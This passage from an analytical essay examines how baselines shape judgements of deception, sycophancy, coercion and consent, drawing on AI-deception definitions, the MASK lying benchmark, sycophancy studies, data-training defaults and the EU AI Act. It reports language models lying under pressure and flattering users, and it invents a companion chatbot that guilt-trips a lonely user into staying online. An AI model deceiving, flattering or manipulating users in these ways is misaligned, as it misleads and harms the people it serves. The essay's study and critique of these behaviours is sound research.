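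Smith and colleagues report that the warnings reduced the shift in belief by 78%, or 12 of 15.30 points. This equals the reduction in the manipulation's effect only if people's beliefs would not have moved without manipulation. If an honest chatbot would have raised their belief by 3 points, the manipulation added 12.3 points in the control group and 0.3 in the warned group, so the warnings removed 98% of its effect. If an honest chatbot would have lowered their belief by 5 points, the manipulation added 20.3 and 8.3 points, and the warnings removed 59%.

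The design also can't show whether the warnings helped people tell good advice from bad or only made them harder to persuade. Participants who saw the warnings rated the chatbot as less reliable and its advice as less helpful, which was correct for this chatbot. A group that talked to an honest chatbot would show how much of the 15.30 points came from manipulation. Another group that saw false warnings about an honest chatbot would show whether the warnings also make people resist good advice.

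## Deception measured against honest behaviour

The experiment by Smith and colleagues did not compare the manipulative chatbot with an honest one. Definitions of deception usually depend on such a comparison. On a common philosophical definition, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli adapted this for AI systems, using a baseline to define "intentionally".

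Their definition uses a structural causal game, a causal model in which some variables are agents' decisions and each agent picks a policy to earn as much utility as it can. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about the proposition.
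3. S does not believe the proposition.

The definition describes beliefs and intentions in terms of behaviour, so applying it doesn't require settling whether software has a mind. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over an alternative. To test this, suppose the outcome were guaranteed. If the alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent chose its policy to get that outcome. Someone has to choose this alternative, which is called the *reference policy*.

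### Attack or retreat

In one of their games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which it is, and either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone.

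The signaller does best by always defending, and the opponent by attacking only signallers that retreat. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent leaves it alone, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. So the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller does not believe this, because it defends whether it is strong or weak and so has no belief about its own strength by the behavioural test.

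That leaves intention. Sahbane and colleagues use the honest policy as the reference, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The signaller's average points are:

| Signaller's policy | If the opponent attacks those who retreat | If the opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |

If the signaller were safe from attack whatever it did, it would do better with the honest policy. Its reason for always defending is therefore to prevent an attack, and a weak signaller that defends is deceiving its opponent.

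Suppose that weak signallers generally defend, and someone uses that practice as the reference. The signaller's policy is then identical to the reference, and preventing an attack cannot be a reason to choose a policy over itself. So by this measure there is no intention and no deception, although the opponent has the same false belief. For the same reason, the doctor who followed the guidelines did no harm when the reference was following the guidelines.

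If the reference policy is to always retreat, the result depends on whether we average over both types of signaller. On average, the signaller would rather defend even if retreating were safe (2.9 against 2.1), because most signallers are strong and strong ones prefer defending. Preventing an attack is therefore not enough to explain its policy, so it does not deceive. But a weak signaller considered alone does deceive, because it would rather retreat if retreating were safe (3 against 2).

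Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition in training, by giving the agent a "shield", a program that compares each new policy with a reference policy known to be safe and rejects the new one if it is deceptive. The agent learned the honest policy. It also learned that policy when trained with path-specific objectives, the method from Farquhar and colleagues that removes an agent's incentive to influence someone. In a second game, the signaller could earn points only by influencing its opponent's guess at a number, and sometimes earned more if the guess was wrong. Path-specific objectives left the signaller with no reason to report anything, while the shielded agent learned to report the number honestly.

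Both games are tiny, and the shield checks every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger games. It also depends on the reference the designer supplies. If the designer started the shield with "always defend", it would allow the bluff.

### No message, an honest message or the usual message

Nine in ten signallers are strong, so the opponent would have left the signaller alone even without seeing a signal. The weak signaller's bluff therefore changed nothing compared with sending no signal.

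One can therefore compare a message with at least three baselines: what the target would have believed without it (inaction), what an honest speaker would have said (norm-based), and what speakers in that setting are commonly expected to say (prevailing practice). These baselines give different answers in everyday cases.

| Case | Compared with no message | Compared with an honest speaker | Compared with what speakers usually say |
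|---|---|---|---|
| A seller doesn't mention that a car's gearbox is failing | Not deceptive | Deceptive if honesty requires disclosure | Depends on whether sellers usually disclose |
| A seller who would accept £8,000 says that £10,000 is the minimum | Deceptive if the buyer believes it | Deceptive | Not deceptive if sellers usually bluff |
| A guest calls a dry cake delicious | Deceptive if the host believes it | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
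| A café advertises "the best coffee in the world" | Probably not deceptive, since few believe it | Deceptive if the owner knows better | Not deceptive |

Under an inaction baseline, pure silence can never count as deceptive, because silence is the baseline. Under the causal-game definition it can, if the reference policy is to disclose the defect. A seller who was certain of the sale would not mind mentioning the faulty gearbox, so staying silent was a way of getting the sale. But describing the reference policy as "honest" leaves open whether it includes disclosure, because some people think honesty only forbids saying false things, while others think it requires volunteering what the listener would obviously want to know.

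Common practice can be used as evidence of what the buyer believes, or as the standard for judging the seller's bluff. An experienced buyer who knows that sellers overstate their minimum by £2,000 will hear "£10,000" and correctly conclude that the seller would accept £8,000. That buyer has no false belief, so there is no deception whatever the reference policy. (A seller who truthfully gave £10,000 as the minimum would mislead this buyer.) But someone buying a first car may take the bluff literally. If common practice is the standard, the seller did nothing deceptive here either, even though the buyer was fooled. Using practice as evidence seems right, but using it as the standard removes protection from the buyers who most need it.

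The same distinction applies to advertising. Hardly anyone takes literally a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world. But if every laptop maker claims ten hours for a six-hour battery, some buyers will still plan around ten hours. Consumer law often asks how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. Even when polite praise fools no one, it can make sincere praise uninformative. If every guest calls every cake delicious, the host can no longer learn anything from a guest who means it.

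### Comparing a model with itself

The best-known test of lying in language models compares what a model says under pressure with what the same model says when nothing is at stake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built it from 1,500 cases, each about a factual claim such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It works in three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
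2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions to check that its answers are consistent.
3. Another language model identifies which version of the claim each answer supports, and a program compares them. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, it counts as a lie.

Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure separates lying from being wrong. A model that has the poverty rate wrong is still honest if it gives the same figure under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

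Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. In the results they highlight, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, and no model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. As a check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, when it was no longer playing a role, whether it had lied. Its replies, excluding evasive ones, matched the test's results 83.6% of the time.

Scores have since improved a great deal. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, the two best models had honesty scores of about 96% by October 2026. But this score is the share of cases in which the model didn't lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief. Those make up roughly 25–35% of cases, so a model that scores 96% may have said what it believed in only 61–71% of all cases.

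MASK deliberately leaves out deception by omission. So a model that plays a car salesman and dodges a question about the gearbox scores as well as one that answers truthfully. Yet when Ren and colleagues separately measured how much models value honesty, their examples of dishonesty included hiding a product defect from a client to close a deal.

The test also leaves out matters of opinion, including most puffery, as well as obvious fiction and role-play. Expectations about when people should tell the truth therefore influence which cases the test includes, even though only the model's own beliefs determine the result.

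The test also doesn't check whether anyone ends up with a false belief. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody, and they treat the intent to mislead as part of the situation. According to Scale Labs, some prompts directly ask for the false position, including about half of those on disinformation. A false press release may mislead its readers even though the user who asked for it knows it is false. In effect, the test applies the standard of an honest author to a model writing on someone else's behalf, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect readers.

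At least one company has used MASK to decide whether to release a model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model lies, and measures it with MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI required a rate below 50% for release, but released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9%, arguing that the result mattered less for a coding model. These rates overstate lying in ordinary use, because the prompt writers were trying to make earlier models lie. Even so, the basis for the 50% limit is unclear, since an honest speaker would score zero.

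### Comparing a model with people

Much flattery makes no factual claim that a test like MASK could check. A chatbot that tells someone "it's understandable that you feel upset" may be encouraging bad behaviour without saying anything false. Researchers call excessive agreement with users, or flattery of them, sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measure it by comparing models' answers with people's. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. For each type of flattery, a model's score is

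S = (1/|P|) Σ_p [s_model(p) − s_human(p)]

where P is a set of prompts, and s is 1 if the answer flatters in that way and 0 if it doesn't. A score of zero means that the model flatters as often as people do.

They tested 11 models, using GPT-4o to label the answers. On 3,027 requests for advice, the average results were:

| Behaviour | Models | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
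| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% | 63 points |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. Models flattered the posters 46 percentage points more often than people did, averaged over the same three behaviours.

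A third set, of 3,777 statements with doubtful assumptions, had no human answers, so Cheng and colleagues used chance as the baseline, as if people would accept half the assumptions. Models failed to challenge 86% of them, which gives a score of 36 points. With a baseline of zero, meaning that nobody should accept any, the same answers score 86. The paper reports results for both baselines so that readers can choose according to how they think a model should ideally behave.

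Newer models still flatter users. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models on 1,000 of the Reddit posts and 1,000 pairs of conflicting accounts. They compared each company's consumer chatbot with its programming interface (API), the version that researchers usually test. Combining all types of sycophancy, the rates were:

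| Model | Consumer chatbot | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Most of the public may therefore get more flattery than the usual tests suggest. Klem and Peters used an answer with no flattery as their baseline, whereas *ELEPHANT* subtracts a human rate, so their percentages are not comparable with its scores. They warn that the measures may count ordinary politeness as sycophancy, and that Reddit's verdicts are not objective moral truth.

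### When people flatter too

People flatter each other, so a standard based on human behaviour allows some flattery. People accepted the user's framing in 60% of the advice requests, and a model that did so equally often would score zero. Some of that acceptance was no doubt appropriate, but the score doesn't measure how much.

The score can also be zero when a model flatters the wrong people. Suppose ten people ask for advice. Human advisers comfort only the two who have just lost a parent, while a model comforts only two others, who have been cruel to their children. Both comfort two of the ten, so the differences cancel and the model appears to behave as people do.

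The result also depends on which people provide the baseline. In an earlier version of the study, *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that Reddit users are advising strangers, which may differ from advising a friend. They add that the forum's users tend to find posters not at fault, though some critics think they are too harsh. If friends flatter more than strangers do, using friends as the baseline would make the same model look less sycophantic.

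One test in *ELEPHANT* does not compare models with people. It gives a model 1,591 conflicts, once from each side, and counts how often the model tells both parties that they are not in the wrong. The models it tested did this in 48% of conflicts on average, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. (DeepSeek-V4-Flash did it in 82.3% of pairs through the API, but in 43.0% in the consumer chatbot.) This is better evidence of flattery than a difference from Reddit users, because the model's two answers contradict each other. However, a model that always blamed both sides would get a perfect score. Cheng and colleagues also assume that people would support only one side, but someone who heard each account from a different friend might well support both.

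We also can't rely on people to object to flattery. In datasets that developers use to train models on human preferences, the preferred answers to requests for advice validated the user slightly more often than the rejected ones did (38% against 33%). *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people viewed excitement positively but not obsequiousness, though both are aspects of sycophancy.

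People may also like flattery that harms them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. An earlier version (2025) reported that participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. A human baseline cannot detect this harm because it only shows how often people flatter.

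The alternative is to ask how much praise someone deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excess praise as

max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

where the warranted amount rises with the quality of what the user said, compared with what one would expect from that person. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves praise that an engineer doesn't. By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers contained excessive praise, as did 15.1% of GPT-5.4's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. It was much more common where quality is harder to judge. Claude praised users excessively in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning, but in only 0.3% of those about chemistry.

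Under this norm-based baseline, praise isn't excused for being common, but someone has to decide what praise is warranted. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted their formula to the judgements of two of the paper's authors, whose agreement with each other was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experienced schoolteachers who independently judged examples agreed less with each other (0.58) and less still with the authors (0.45 on average). The measure also doesn't test whether the model would give the same opinion of the work under neutral questioning, so it can identify excessive praise but can't show that the praise was a lie.

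## Coercion and consent: what people are entitled to expect

People can coerce others without deceiving them. A robber who says "your money or your life" may be telling the truth. On the most common view, the robber's proposal is coercive because it is a threat, and distinguishing threats from offers requires a baseline. A threat would make someone worse off than the baseline, while an offer would leave them at least as well off.

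The wording of a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat or an offer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a drug company, like a robber, could say "your money or your life" to someone who needs its medicine. To apply the test, we take the result the person would like less, whether of agreeing or of refusing, and compare it with the baseline. The robber's victim will get hurt if she keeps her wallet, and people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, so the proposal is a threat. A travel agent's customer will get no holiday if he doesn't pay, but people don't normally get free holidays, so that proposal is an offer.

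### The enslaved man's choice

The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set out the framework that most later writers have used. On a simplified version of his account, one person coerces another out of doing something if he credibly says he will make doing it less attractive, and the other holds back partly for that reason. Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

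"Normal" and "expected" can each describe what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick invented a case in which these meanings give different answers. A slaveholder who beats an enslaved man every morning promises to skip the next beating if the man carries out a certain task. If the man refuses, he will get the beating he would have had anyway, so the proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens. But he is entitled not to be beaten at all, so it is a threat compared with what ought to happen.

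Under the first baseline, the slaveholder's earlier cruelty makes his present conduct look better. His words count as an offer because he has beaten the man for years, but the same words would be a threat if he had never beaten him before.

When the two baselines lead to different conclusions, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The enslaved man would prefer the baseline without beatings, so he has received a threat. This gets the case right, but the rule has trouble with an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, summarised in the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026). A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. His customers would prefer the old prices as the baseline, so Nozick's rule, taken literally, makes the price rise a threat.

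| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what the person is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| A robber demands a wallet at gunpoint | Threat | Threat |
| A travel agent asks for payment | Offer | Offer |
| The slaveholder promises to skip a beating | Offer | Threat |
| The merchant raises his prices | Threat | Offer |

Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences as the baseline in every case, since it is unclear why they should matter only when the other baselines disagree. But most workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so by that baseline an employer who says that people who don't work will lose their jobs is making a coercive threat.

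### Wertheimer's baseline

The right-hand column of the table is close to the view that Alan Wertheimer defended in his 1987 book *Coercion*. Philosophers call his baseline "moralised" because applying it requires a moral judgement. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it meets two conditions:

- If the recipient refuses, the proposer will make them worse off than they ought to be. Often this means violating their rights.
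- The recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

The second condition also needs a moral judgement. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet refusing would still be a reasonable choice if they were told to commit a murder.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on the recipient's rights. Suppose a lifeguard won't rescue a drowning swimmer unless she promises him £1,000. This is a threat, because the swimmer is entitled to be rescued. If a passing stranger with a boat asks for the same sum, and strangers have no duty to rescue people, it is an offer. The swimmer drowns in both cases if she refuses. Duties similarly separated harming from failing to benefit when the clerk and the friend each kept the golf clubs.

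The main objection is that applying this test requires a prior theory of rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, observes that people object to coercion because it undermines freedom. If rights set the baseline, people have to settle who was entitled to what before they can say whether anyone's freedom has suffered. Suppose a landless labourer must accept a very low wage or go hungry. Someone who thinks the landowner acquired the land fairly will call the proposal an offer, while someone who thinks the labourer was entitled to a share of the land will call it a threat. Neither can persuade the other by appealing to coercion, because each used a view about property to decide whether the proposal was coercive.

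A moralised baseline also makes it hard to explain justified coercion. Police officers tell a burglar to come quietly or they will drag him to the station. If he has no right to remain free, they aren't threatening to make him worse off than he ought to be. Yet this looks like coercion, and most people would call it justified coercion.

Zimmerman's own baseline is what the recipient would face if the proposer had not interfered. In his example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island work that pays barely enough to live on. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats, the proper comparison is with the life the person could have had on the mainland, so the offer is coercive. The same baseline works for the enslaved man, since nobody would be beating him if the slaveholder left him alone. But it is not always clear what counts as interference. If the employer merely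 owns all the timber on the island and won't sell any, we have to decide whether enforcing that ownership interferes with anyone, which is again a dispute about property.

In 1923 the law professor Robert Hale called all such restrictions coercive, whatever anyone's rights. He argued that a factory owner coerces workers by keeping them out of the factory unless they accept his terms, and that workers coerce the owner by withholding their labour. This approach needs no theory of rights, but if both sides of every bargain coerce each other, calling a bargain coercive doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, looks instead at the coercer's power. The slaveholder can enforce his decisions by violence, so he coerces the enslaved man whatever baseline we choose.

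Wertheimer has a reply to the charge that his test assumes a theory of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thinks several baselines are useful and the choice depends on what is at issue. A judge deciding whether to enforce a contract is already deciding what the parties owe each other, so a baseline of rights is appropriate. Someone who only wants to predict whether the enslaved man will do the task can use the baseline of what usually happens to him. The reply works well in court, where the law supplies most of the rights. It helps little with the dispute between the labourer and the landowner, which is about what rights people should have.

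### What silence means

Coercion can make consent invalid, for example to a medical procedure, as Kiener notes in *Coercion*. But people agree to most things online without anyone threatening them, and often without reading what they agree to. The default then matters, because silence counts as refusal under an opt-in rule and as consent under an opt-out rule.

Suppose a website has 1,000 users and wants to train an AI model on their posts. One hundred users would be glad to help, 200 object, and 700 never see the notice. If everyone with an opinion acts on it, the company gets the posts of 100 people under opt-in and 800 under opt-out. Users' wishes are the same in both cases, but the company could truthfully report either that 10% of users agreed or that 80% did not object.

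The European Union's highest court considered silence of this kind in *Planet49* (2019). A company's sign-up page had a pre-ticked box for agreeing to advertising cookies, which are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device. The court ruled that leaving the tick in place was not consent. As HSF Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity active consent is required* (2019) explains, the judges thought it impossible to tell objectively whether such a user had agreed, because the user might have ignored the message. They added that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, expressly requires a statement or "clear affirmative action".

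This baseline is norm-based, so it would make no difference if every other website also used ticked boxes. But it applies only when a company relies on consent. Companies can also rely on "legitimate interests", which the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes as a balancing test. The company must have a legitimate interest and need the data to pursue it, and someone then has to weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people affected. If the company passes the test, it can use people's data without asking first, although they may object. An opt-out default can therefore be lawful even in a legal system where a ticked box does not count as consent.

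### Training on what people post

AI chatbots now usually collect conversations to improve their answers unless the user opts out. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all do this, and *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) explains how to opt out.

A dispute over Meta's terms in October 2026 shows how much the default matters. Meta changed its terms for business accounts to let it use content from connected websites to develop and train its products. Cole (2026) reports in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that many artists and small businesses were furious. Meta postponed the change from October 30 to November 20, removed the word "train" and limited the permission to its advertising and business products. Cole thinks the new wording still leaves Meta plenty of room to use the material to develop products.

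People in the UK and EU could object to Meta's AI using their personal information by filling in a form that asked for their reasons. At least two users reported that Meta had approved their objections. Cole, whose accounts are American, couldn't see the option from the United States. When Cole connected through London, the option appeared but led to an error page. People in Norway can also opt out, but Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) reported the data protection authority's warning that it is almost impossible to be sure.

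Users who can't opt out can still close their accounts. Whether "accept the new terms or leave" is a threat depends on the baseline, as it did for the merchant. Measured against last month's terms, it is a threat, because losing the account is worse than keeping it on those terms. But if users have no right to an account on the old terms, Meta has only made them a poorer offer. A business that has spent ten years building up its customers on Instagram may have no reasonable alternative to accepting, which would meet Wertheimer's second condition but not his first.

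Defenders of opt-out can fairly point out that silence doesn't show refusal either. Many of the 700 users who never saw the notice might not mind, and an opt-in rule would exclude them all. The choice of default should therefore depend partly on which mistake is worse. If a company wrongly leaves people out, it can ask them again later, but it can't easily remove wrongly included posts from a model it has already trained. That favours opt-in, particularly for sensitive material.

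Neither default protects people who don't know that anyone is using their data. An AI agent with access to someone's email can also read what other people have written to them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission notes in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026) that these people probably don't know the agent exists. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through such tools, but they promised not to after the regulator told them it would break the GDPR. For model training in general, the regulator still reminds people of their right to opt out.

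### When an expectation wears away

After a few years of opt-out defaults, a company might argue that users now expect their posts to be used for training. American courts have faced a similar argument about police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have asked whether the police violated an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. "Expectation" here, as in Nozick's "expected course of events", can mean what people predict or what they are entitled to.

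*Kyllo v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2001, began when federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home. Early one morning in 1992, they pointed a thermal imager at the house from a car across the street. The garage roof and one wall were unusually hot, which suggested the powerful lamps that indoor growers use. The agents used this evidence, along with tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

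The Court held, by five votes to four, that the scan was a search and presumptively needed a warrant. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion relies on two baselines. The first is historical, since the ruling was meant to preserve the degree of privacy that people had against the government when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791. The second is prevailing practice. Police conduct a search when they use technology to learn about the inside of a home that they would otherwise have had to enter, "at least" if the device is "not in general public use".

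Those baselines conflict once a device becomes popular. If every phone had a thermal camera, the agents might be able to scan the same house without a warrant, although nobody could have done so in 1791. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, called this "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy probably grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also objected that the majority did not say how much use counts as general. Manufacturers had already made thousands of thermal imagers, and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number.

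The ruling's "at least" leaves open whether protection ends when a device becomes common, and in a footnote the majority declined to reconsider the matter because thermal imaging was plainly not routine. But the Court had already treated a technology's routine use as a reason to deny protection. In 1986 it held that police could look into a man's yard from a plane at 1,000 feet without a warrant, because private and commercial flights were so common that he could not reasonably expect his marijuana plants to go unseen.

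That decision makes some sense, since it would be odd to forbid police officers from noticing what any passenger can see. But people can learn to predict an intrusion without accepting it. Stevens quoted an earlier case that distinguished a reasonable interest in privacy from a mere expectation, however well founded, that the authorities won't find something out. Courts that take this distinction seriously need a standard of reasonableness other than current practice. Scalia's historical baseline provides one for the inside of a home, but he admitted that the *Katz* test is harder to refine for places such as cars and telephone booths.

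### Judging a flow of data by its setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues for a different standard, that information should move in ways that suit the setting it comes from. A norm for such a flow specifies who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and under what conditions it may be passed on. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives the example that many people would be happy for their doctor to share their records with another doctor, but not to sell them to a marketing company. Only the recipient and the conditions differ between the two cases.

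On this view, people don't lose their privacy just because a device becomes popular. Even if all the neighbours owned thermal cameras, the norms about what the police may learn from a home could stay the same. The view also explains what is wrong with training on private messages, since a company would be using a message sent to a friend in confidence for a purpose that neither friend had in mind. This would be true even if the company had offered an opt-out form that went unnoticed.

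Nissenbaum herself raised the objection that if existing norms decide which flows are acceptable, the theory seems to favour convention, including bad conventions. She answers that existing norms have only a presumption in their favour, which a new practice can overcome. Deciding whether it does means comparing the old and new flows by their effects on people's interests, on values such as autonomy and fairness, and on the purposes of the setting. Suppose hospitals have always sent test results to doctors, who decide what to tell their patients. An app that sends the results directly to patients breaks this norm, but it could still be acceptable if it helps patients look after their health and make their own decisions. Selling the results to advertisers would break the same norm without serving any purpose of medicine.

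This is a real answer to the charge, because it makes the final test a norm-based baseline, uses existing practice only as a starting point, and puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to change the flow. But the approach requires people to agree on what a setting is for, and the comparison begins only when something new breaks an old norm, so a harmful practice that is already accepted may never be examined. After the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill extended Nissenbaum's approach to technological change in general, Ibo van de Poel raised a similar worry about harmful new technologies that break no norm. O'Neill replied in 2023, arguing among other things that the approach can balance caution with the need for change.

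A technology can also change a setting so much that it is unclear which norms apply. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues against using contextual integrity in such cases. Chatbots may be such a technology. Someone who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage might expect the confidentiality of a doctor or the discretion of a friend, or might assume that the company keeps a record, as a search engine would. If the norm comes from what chatbot companies already do, they are allowed to train on the conversation unless the user opts out.

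## Manipulation in European and American law

Laws against manipulation mostly start from a counterfactual baseline rather than from common practice. If common practice were the baseline, companies could make almost any chatbot behavior acceptable by all adopting it. In both the European Union and the United States, the usual tests include whether a practice led people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. That test isn't enough on its own, because every successful advertisement changes people's decisions. Lawmakers therefore add further conditions, some of which make common practice relevant again.

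An invented case shows how the laws differ. Nora, an adult who lives alone, pays a monthly subscription for a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend. One night she types that she is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it gets lonely without her and begs her to stay, and she talks to it for another hour. The company has tested this plea on randomly chosen users, who stayed for another 17 minutes on average, compared with 2 minutes for those who got a plain goodbye.

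### The AI Act's four conditions

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of AI practices outright. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, applies only if all of the following are true:

1. An AI system uses a subliminal technique, or one that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
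3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act leaves most of these terms undefined, so their interpretation depends largely on *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the Commission published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices*.

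Nora's chatbot uses no subliminal technique, because she can read the plea, but it could still be manipulative. Some definitions require manipulation to be covert, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives guilt trips as an example of manipulation that people can see happening. The European Commission agrees that the ban can cover influence people notice but can't resist. The plea could also be manipulative if nobody at the company wrote it and the chatbot learned to beg because training rewarded long conversations.

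The plea may also be deceptive, since the chatbot presumably isn't lonely. Under the guidelines, though, a chatbot that incidentally makes things up may not count as deceptive, given the "state of the art of generative AI", especially if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. This allowance is partly a prevailing-practice baseline, because what counts as excusable depends on how well such systems generally work, so an error rate that was excusable in 2025 may not be once most chatbots do much better.

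The second condition uses a stricter standard. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Few people choosing what to watch could meet that standard, even without manipulation. The condition is workable only because it concerns a substantial reduction in someone's ability to decide, which means comparing how well they decide with and without the technique. Franklin and colleagues suggested defining an informed decision as one that is, among other things, free of manipulation. This would be circular, because the ban uses informed decisions to help identify manipulation.

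### What "otherwise" means

The third condition is a plain counterfactual baseline, but the Act doesn't specify the alternative. The guidelines use at least three in different places.

| Nora's alternative | Where the guidelines use it | What she might have done |
|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot without the manipulative technique | Explaining manipulative techniques | Gone to bed at eleven |
| No contact with the AI system | Explaining deceptive chatbots | Watched videos until two |
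| The same influence, but with full awareness of it | Separating manipulation from persuasion | Stayed anyway, or cancelled her subscription |

If Nora would otherwise have watched videos until two, the chatbot got her to bed two hours earlier. But its plea still kept her up an hour later than a plain goodbye would have. The best reading seems to be a comparison with the same chatbot without the plea, because Article 5 bans techniques rather than chatbots. The company made the same comparison in its experiment. The third alternative resembles the ideal user Carroll and colleagues imagined when they defined natural preference shifts, and it is just as hard to observe.

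The European Commission says an authority need only prove that the technique is likely to affect the average individual in the group the system targets, not what Nora herself would have done. Where a system tailors its influence closely to each person, authorities may look at particular individuals instead. A chatbot that can draw on a year of Nora's conversations could well be such a system.

### How much harm is significant

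One late night is not significant harm, but a year of them might be, particularly if Nora stops seeing her friends. The European Commission's factors for judging significance include severity, scale, duration, the vulnerability of those affected, the "existing state" and the cumulative effect of many actions. It bases these partly on analogies with other areas of EU law, citing two court rulings about protected natural sites. The harm doesn't have to have happened yet.

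Two of the Commission's examples are companion apps. One makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The other is human-like to make it more appealing, and this increases engagement but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Only the first could fall under the ban. An app that sends messages urging users to stay could match either example, depending on how it affects them afterwards.

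Finding that out requires another comparison. Lonely people are probably more likely to use companion apps, so unhappiness among heavy users wouldn't show that the app caused it. The guidelines also exclude harm from outside causes that the provider couldn't foresee, such as depression brought on by events in a user's own life. The best evidence would come from running the company's experiment for several months and measuring users' wellbeing as well as their time in the app. But the company is the one that could run it, and it has little reason to want the answer.

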